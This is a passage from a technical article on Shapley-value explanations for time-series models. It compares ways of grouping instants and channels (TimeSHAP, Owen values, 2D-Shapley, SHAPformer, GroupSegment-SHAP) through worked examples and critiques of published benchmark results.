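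Another example, in Jullum and colleagues' guide to the package, shows what grouping by variable can hide. For a forecast two days ahead, the two temperature lags receive +0.40 and −0.50. They add up to only −0.10, so a reader who saw just the total would think that temperature hardly mattered, yet the model was fitted to temperature alone. Wind on the last observed day receives −1.47, the largest value in magnitude, even though the model does not use wind, because the example uses conditional fillers.

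### How the choice of groups changes the ranking

A group that is too broad can hide opposite effects, as here, and it leaves the engineer with more devices to check. It also changes the values of players outside the group. Suppose an alarm gains 0.60 if a flow sensor, a level sensor and a valve are all abnormal, and a pump separately adds 0.25. The same model and window give these values:

| Players | Values | Ranked first |
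|---|---|---|
| all four separate | flow 0.20, level 0.20, valve 0.20, pump 0.25 | pump |
| flow and level together | flow and level 0.30, valve 0.30, pump 0.25 | valve, tied with flow and level |
| valve and pump together | flow 0.20, level 0.20, valve and pump 0.45 | valve and pump |
| flow, level and valve together | flow, level and valve 0.60, pump 0.25 | flow, level and valve |

Merging the two sensors moves the valve above the pump in the ranking, although nothing about the valve has changed. The valve rises because the 0.60 is now split between two players instead of three. The ranking would change in the same way if any one of the three abnormal readings were enough to produce the 0.60.

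An analyst who tries several partitions could pick one that ranks a favoured device first or keeps an embarrassing one out of first place. It is safest to fix the groups before computing any values, based on how people will use the results. If a broad group ranks first, the analyst can split it and recalculate, though this may change the other players' values. A device that ranks first under only one reasonable partition is a weak candidate for the cause of the alarm.

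## Can one explanation show both the moment and the channel?

An operator who knows which sensor triggered an alarm will often want to know which of its readings were responsible. Separate values for instants and channels can't always show this, because different patterns of cells can produce the same two sets of values. A value for every cell would show it, but the water plant's window has 690 cells. As a compromise, some researchers give separate values only to a few promising cells, some split each group's value among its members, and others build players that cover several channels for part of the window.

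### Isolating a few promising cells

TimeSHAP's cell-level explanation starts from its explanations by event and by feature. Bento and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Prune the distant past into one block, as before.
2. Compute the event values and the feature values, and keep each event and feature whose value exceeds a threshold θ in size. (They used 0.1.)
3. Wherever a kept event crosses a kept feature, make that cell a player.
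4. Merge the other cells of each kept event into one player, and do the same for each kept feature.
5. Merge everything that remains into one last player.
6. Compute the Shapley values of this new game.

If E events and F features are kept, the game has F·E + F + E + 2 players, the last two being the pruned block and the leftover cells. Bento and colleagues give an example with 60 events and 10 features, or 600 cells. Pruning merges the first 53 events into one block, and two events and three features pass the threshold. This leaves 6 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 13 players and 8,192 coalitions, few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

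The new game also lets us check each crossing. In the model 3a₂ + 3a₃ + 4b₁, the top instant (1) and the top channel (a) cross at a₁, which the model doesn't use. As a separate player, a₁ would receive 0.

In the fraud study, for the account with a score of 0.84, the transaction type of an enrolment four steps before the latest event received an attribution of 0.274. This cell combines the top event and the top feature. The event type of the same enrolment received 0.091, and its remaining features together received 0.153. The client's age mattered mostly at events below the threshold, as expected for a value that hardly changes between events.

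The 0.274 is odd, because the bank records a transaction type only for transactions, and an enrolment isn't one. The cell presumably holds a blank or a placeholder, which the network can use as a signal that the event was not a payment. The event type carries the same information, so the Shapley values may split the credit for one fact between the two cells. An analyst who concluded that the transaction type was suspicious would be misreading the result.

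The account with a score of 0.57 is easier to interpret. The amount of the latest transaction received an attribution of 0.21, although it was one of more than 2,000 cells. All the events below the threshold together received only 0.005.

Bento and colleagues postulate that the most important cells lie at these crossings, but they don't prove it. For a counterexample, we can add one cell to the earlier model whose effects cancel in both directions:

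$$f=3a_1-3a_2-3b_1+3b_2+5c_3$$

The instants receive 0, 0 and 5, and so do the channels. TimeSHAP would therefore isolate c₃ and put the four active cells of channels a and b among the leftovers, which receive 0, so the explanation would not show those four cells.

A cell disappears this way only if both its row and its column fall below the threshold θ. Otherwise, it remains part of a visible group. Even partial cancellation can push both below θ. An analyst who doubts a near-zero value for the leftover cells can split them into a few blocks and recalculate.

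### Splitting a group's value among its members

*Owen values*, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, give every cell a value while keeping the groups together. Shapley's formula averages a cell's contribution over every order in which the cells could arrive. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another.

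Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, give the formula. For a cell i in group G, with g groups in all, it is

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H\subseteq\mathcal{G}\setminus\{G\}}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}w_H\,w_S\,\bigl[v(U_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(U_H\cup S)\bigr]$$

$$w_H=\frac{|H|!\,(g-|H|-1)!}{g!}\qquad w_S=\frac{|S|!\,(|G|-|S|-1)!}{|G|!}$$

Here H is a set of groups other than G, U_H is the set of all their cells, and S is the set of members of G that come before i. Both weights are Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order within G.

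The Owen values of the cells in G always add up to G's grouped Shapley value, but the cells' ordinary Shapley values may not. The Owen value splits each interaction's dividend equally among the groups involved, then splits each group's share equally among its cells in that interaction.

Take f = 2a₃ + 6a₁a₃b₃ again, and suppose we group by instant. The interaction touches instants 1 and 3, so each gets 3. Cell a₁ keeps all of instant 1's share, while a₃ and b₃ split the other 3. If we group by channel instead, a₁ and a₃ share 3, and b₃ keeps 3. Adding the 2 that a₃ earns alone gives the following values:

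| Method | a₁ | b₁ | a₃ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cell values | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Owen values, grouped by instant | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Owen values, grouped by channel | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2D-Shapley | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Each row adds up to 8. Both Owen rows correctly assign zero to b₁, but they differ on a₁ and b₃, which play the same role in the model, so the result still depends on which axis is grouped first. Grouping by instant keeps the instant totals of 3 and 5, but the cells of channel a then add up to 6.5, although the channel gets 5 as a single player. Grouping by channel keeps the channel totals but not the instant totals. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to measures of this kind, also warns that grouping can change the attributions substantially.

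The last row of the table comes from a method that treats both axes alike. Liu, Just and colleagues (2023), in *2D-Shapley*, designed it to price pieces of a training dataset, where the two axes are samples and features, but one can apply the same formula to a window. A coalition is a set S of instants together with a set F of channels, and it keeps only the cells where they cross. The contribution of instant t and channel d is

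$$v(S\cup t,F\cup d)+v(S,F)-v(S\cup t,F)-v(S,F\cup d)$$

Averaging this with Shapley's weights on both axes gives the cell's value. The cell values then add up to the grouped values of both games, which are 3 and 5 by instant and 5 and 3 by channel. But b₁ gets 1.5 although the model never uses it. No coalition can keep a₁, a₃ and b₃ without also keeping b₁, so the method can't show that b₁ is irrelevant.

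No other rule can avoid this trade-off. If b₁ is 0, a₁ must be 3 to match the instant totals, and b₃ must be 3 to match the channel totals. That leaves only 2 for a₃, which is what it contributes alone, so a₃ gets no credit for the interaction, even though the interaction depends on it as much as on a₁ and b₃. A table of cell values therefore can't always match both sets of totals, assign zero to unused cells, and treat equally necessary cells alike.

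Owen values also need far fewer coalitions than ordinary cell values, because they partly mask only one group at a time. If the plant's six stages are the groups and each contains ten one-second blocks, the 60 blocks have 2⁶⁰ possible coalitions. Owen values use about 196,000 of them, and 2D-Shapley uses about 64,000. With 500 background windows and the speed assumed earlier for the small network, calculating the Owen values would take about seven and a half minutes.

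For larger problems, Sussek and Heindorf sample both levels. To split one event's value, they draw k coalitions of the other events and l coalitions of the event's own features, and run the model on every combination. They explain networks that predict new links in records of activity on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. They split each event's value into contributions from its features, its timestamp, and the user or item it came from. This split showed them that a common implementation of one such network extracted the timestamps wrongly, an error they could not have traced to the timestamp from the event's total value alone.

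Groups can also contain other groups, such as seconds within devices within stages. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, do something similar with heart recordings. Their players are properties, such as height and slope, of a named stretch of a heartbeat on one lead. They use Owen values to total the credit for each stretch, then add up the stretches on each lead. For a network that detects thickened heart muscle, lead V1 received 39.8% of the credit, lead I 36.6% and lead II 23.5%. The researchers note that a standard diagnostic rule uses V1 and not lead II, but that rule doesn't use lead I either, so the agreement is only partial. The lead totals are also sums rather than grouped Shapley values, because the leads were not players.

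### Splitting past demand by day

Hertel and colleagues use Owen values in SHAPformer, their network for forecasting electricity demand, so that its 13 groups of inputs aren't all treated as equal players. The method first assigns past demand a single value, treating it as one player alongside the other six channels, and then splits that value among the seven days.

Dividing past demand therefore doesn't increase its total credit in SHAPformer's published values. In the earlier example of eight interchangeable players, past demand would get 1/2 (1/14 per day) instead of 7/8, and the hour channel would get the other 1/2.

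The calculation needs no filler values because of how the network combines its inputs. SHAPformer is a Transformer, a network whose *attention* layers take weighted averages of information from different inputs. Each input i gets a score $s_i$, which the layer converts into a weight:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

SHAPformer masks an input by setting its attention score to −∞, so its weight becomes exactly 0 and the other weights still add up to 1. It masks whole channels in one kind of attention layer and days in another. During training, each day and each of the other channels has a 50% chance of being masked.

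Each coalition then takes only one run. Hertel and colleagues compare this with PermutationSHAP, which adds the inputs in random orders. With every reading as a player and 100 background samples, PermutationSHAP needed about 4.4 million runs and took 484 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for SHAPformer. A version of WindowSHAP with the same 13 groups took 3.5 seconds. Most of the speed-up comes from grouping, and the rest requires longer training for SHAPformer, 3.5 hours instead of 16 minutes.

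Training on masked inputs also changes what v(S) means. A network trained this way learns to estimate the expected demand given only the kept inputs, so its values resemble the conditional ones discussed earlier. Hertel and colleagues argue that the explanations are true to both the network and the data.

On artificial demand data with known correct explanations, SHAPformer's local explanations had an average error of 0.016, compared with 0.049 for WindowSHAP, the next best method. The test favours SHAPformer because its explanations, like the correct ones, respect the dependencies between inputs, while the other methods sample each group separately. The other methods also explained a different network, so some of their error may come from that network. On real demand data, SHAPformer's importance scores varied by 1.6 percentage points between training runs, four times as much as WindowSHAP's.

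Masking a past day in SHAPformer also hides that day's weather and calendar information. Hertel and colleagues assume this has a negligible effect, because the network uses those inputs mainly to interpret the day's demand. If they are wrong, part of a day's Shapley value is due to its weather rather than its demand.

### Blocks of channels and time

Kim and Park's GroupSegment-SHAP chooses neither axis first. Each player is a group of related channels over one stretch of time, and each group of channels has its own cuts. Kim and Park construct the players in four steps:

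1. Measure the dependence between every two channels with HSIC, using training data. Treat the results as the strengths of links in a network of channels, and look for clusters. If the network had K completely separate clusters, a matrix called its normalised Laplacian would have exactly K eigenvalues equal to zero. Real clusters are never that separate, so the method looks for a jump in the eigenvalues and puts K there.
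2. Take the window to be explained and consider each possible cut for the first group of channels. Compare the readings on the left of the cut with those on the right, using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar k_{LL}+\bar k_{RR}-2\,\bar k_{LR}$$

The three terms are the average similarities within the left side, within the right side, and between the two sides. If identical readings have a similarity of 1, the result is about 0 when both sides look alike, and 2 when each side is constant and the similarity between them is 0.

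3. Accept a cut if its discrepancy is larger than chance would explain, and then search both sides for more cuts. To set the threshold, shuffle the readings 50 times and find the level that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed. Stop when no cut passes or the pieces would become too short. Repeat this for every other group.
4. Make each group's segments into players.

Suppose flow and pressure form one group with a cut after second 6, and a valve forms another with cuts after seconds 3 and 8. The cuts divide the first group into two players and the second into three, so the game has five players, and every cell belongs to exactly one of them. Kim and Park estimate the Shapley values by adding the players in random orders, using each channel's average to fill the cells of players not yet added.

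Both kinds of boundary have weaknesses. The dependence measure compares readings from the same moment, so it may miss a pump that affects a tank level a minute later. The shuffling test treats the order of readings as irrelevant, but neighbouring readings in a slow series resemble each other, so the test could place boundaries at many points in a tank level that is only drifting. The minimum length and the cap on the number of segments would then determine the number of players.

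In a stock-market example, the network reads 20 days of data and forecasts the next day's return. For 29 April 2022, when the S&P 500 fell by 3.63%, the largest contribution to the forecast was −0.009, from two moving averages over the most recent days. The dollar index and the oil price over the last few days contributed −0.006, and gold contributed +0.005.

Kim and Park interpret the negative values as warning signs before the fall. But the recent moving averages also ranked first in the quiet period they chose for comparison, with a contribution of −0.008, so they are a poor explanation of what was different about the fall. The network's typical error on these data is 0.014, larger than any of these contributions. The index usually moves by about 1% a day, so the network may forecast little better than a constant guess.

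### How well do the blocks score?

Kim and Park used deletion tests to compare their method with five others on four datasets. Each score is the area under the rising loss curve, and the scales differ between datasets.

| Data | Channels | Average players | GroupSegment-SHAP | Best other method | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone motion sensors | 9 | 35.8 | 3.955 | 3.453 (SequenceSHAP) | 2.294 |
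| Electricity transformer | 7 | 24.0 | 26.524 | 24.411 (TSHAP) | 14.867 |
| Heart recordings | 12 | 31.8 | 0.171 | 0.132 (SequenceSHAP) | 0.098 |
| Stock market | 11 | 11.9 | 5.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.70 × 10⁻⁵ (SequenceSHAP) | 2.41 × 10⁻⁵ |

SequenceSHAP cuts the window into segments that all channels share, and TSHAP slides a window along the series. GroupSegment-SHAP scored highest on all four datasets, by statistically significant margins. It also came first in all eight tests with two other kinds of network, although its smallest lead in those tests was only about 2%.

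Grouping channels seems to matter more than finding the cuts. On the transformer data, the full method scored 25.86. Using the evenly spaced cuts described earlier lowered the score to 23.25, while treating every channel separately lowered it to 18.15.

Having fewer players doesn't explain the benefit of grouping. In another comparison on the same data, random groups, equal in number to the HSIC groups, scored 16.2, well below the 22.1 for single channels.

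The evidence for the detected cuts is weaker. The single-channel version scored 18.15 in one experiment and 22.1 in the other, and the full method's score ranges from 25.9 to 28.9 across the paper's tables, partly because the settings differ. The advantage of detected cuts is only 2.6 points, and Kim and Park report no margin of error for it.

The experiment also didn't test the channel groups over the whole window, with no cuts in time. That version would be an ordinary feature-group game, and without it we can't tell how much dividing the groups in time adds.

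### Comparing explanations with different units

Values for an instant, a channel and a block describe different things. To compare them, Kim and Park spread each player's value evenly over its cells and ranked all the cells.

Spreading a group's value evenly over its cells penalises single-axis methods for not distinguishing between those cells, which they aren't designed to do. Suppose a network reads seven channels but uses only channel a at instant 3. A perfect explanation by instant gives the whole value to instant 3. After spreading, all seven cells of that instant have the same value, so a deletion test may mask six irrelevant cells before the relevant one, even though the explanation identified the correct instant.

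Spreading affects blocks too. On the transformer data, the average block has 28 cells, compared with seven for an instant. A method does better in this comparison when its players have the same shape as the evidence, even if they are larger. Masking a solid block may also do more damage than masking scattered cells, because a network can often make up for one missing reading from its neighbours. Masking the same blocks in random order would show how much of the score comes from their shape.

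The test on artificial data has a similar problem. The patterns that determined the outcome were themselves groups of channels over segments, and Kim and Park acknowledge that this construction may favour their method. Each window had 100 instants and 12 channels. They scored each explanation by dividing the number of true cells it marked by the number of cells that were marked, true or both. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, SequenceSHAP 0.324 and TimeSHAP 0.081.

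The data had four groups of channels and five segments. If these were equal in size, a true pattern would cover 3 channels and 20 instants, or 60 cells. A perfect explanation by instant would mark those 20 instants across all 12 channels, or 240 cells, and score 60/240 = 0.25. A perfect explanation by channel would mark the 3 channels across all 100 instants, or 300 cells, and score 0.20. Neither could reach 0.403. But TimeSHAP's 0.081 is far below 0.25, so the shape of the patterns accounts for only part of its low score.

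On heart recordings with stretches marked by cardiologists, Menadjiev and colleagues kept each stretch's value fixed and changed only how they distributed it over the instants inside. Spreading the value evenly scored 0.688 for overlap with the marked stretches, while concentrating it on the most sensitive instants scored 0.406. Spreading it evenly often lost its advantage on real recordings where the method had to find the stretches itself. Two methods can therefore differ in overlap only because they distribute value differently within stretches.

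A fairer comparison would mask whole instants to test the instant values and whole channels to test the channel values. Kim and Park's comparison includes no method that explains by whole channel. They left out ShaTS on the grounds that it needs groups defined by experts, but it can also treat each channel as a player or use the groups that HSIC found. Their version of WindowSHAP may also have been weaker than the original, in which each player is one channel over one stretch of time. They describe WindowSHAP as a time-centred method, and its cell-overlap scores on the artificial data are identical to TSHAP's.

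Menadjiev and colleagues found that GroupSegment-SHAP did worse than both TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP in a test of how closely each method's ranking of the players matched the change in the network's output when each player was removed. On single heartbeats, with realistic curves replacing the removed parts, GroupSegment-SHAP scored 0.453, TimeSHAP 0.591, and the two versions of WindowSHAP 0.625 and 0.646.

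That result is only limited evidence about the full method, because each recording had one channel, so there was nothing to group. Menadjiev and colleagues also found no published code, so they wrote their own version of the software, which they were testing as a competitor to GRAIL. The result is consistent with Kim and Park's finding that detected cuts do worse than even ones when channels are separate.

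The scores also depended on what replaced the removed parts. On artificial data, GRAIL scored 0.872 and GroupSegment-SHAP −0.361 when the replacements were realistic curves, which GRAIL itself uses. With a simpler replacement, closer to the one GroupSegment-SHAP uses, GRAIL scored −0.184 and GroupSegment-SHAP 0.525.

### Stability and speed

Kim and Park also checked whether the explanations depend on the background. They changed the background ten times for one window from each dataset and compared the resulting maps of cell values. GroupSegment-SHAP's maps stayed very similar on all four datasets. WindowSHAP's and TSHAP's were fairly stable, and those of KernelSHAP, which treats each cell as a player, changed the most. Four windows are a small sample, and a map made of a few large blocks can vary in fewer ways than one made of hundreds of cells. Changing the filler from averages to zeros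 or noise lowered the deletion score on the transformer data by less than 5%.

The method's speed relative to others depends on the data. These are the average times for one explanation, in seconds:

| Data | GroupSegment-SHAP | TimeSHAP | WindowSHAP | TSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone motion sensors | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Electricity transformer | 0.47 | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Heart recordings | 2.38 | 29.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
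| Stock market | 1.19 | 2.81 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

On the heart recordings, GroupSegment-SHAP was about 12 times as fast as TimeSHAP, which had 1,000 instants to explain, but took nearly ten times as long as WindowSHAP. The search for cuts probably takes much of that time. GroupSegment-SHAP computes the channel groups only once, but it has to search for cuts in each of the eight groups for every new window. Evenly spaced cuts would avoid the search, and on the transformer data they lowered the deletion score by only 10%.
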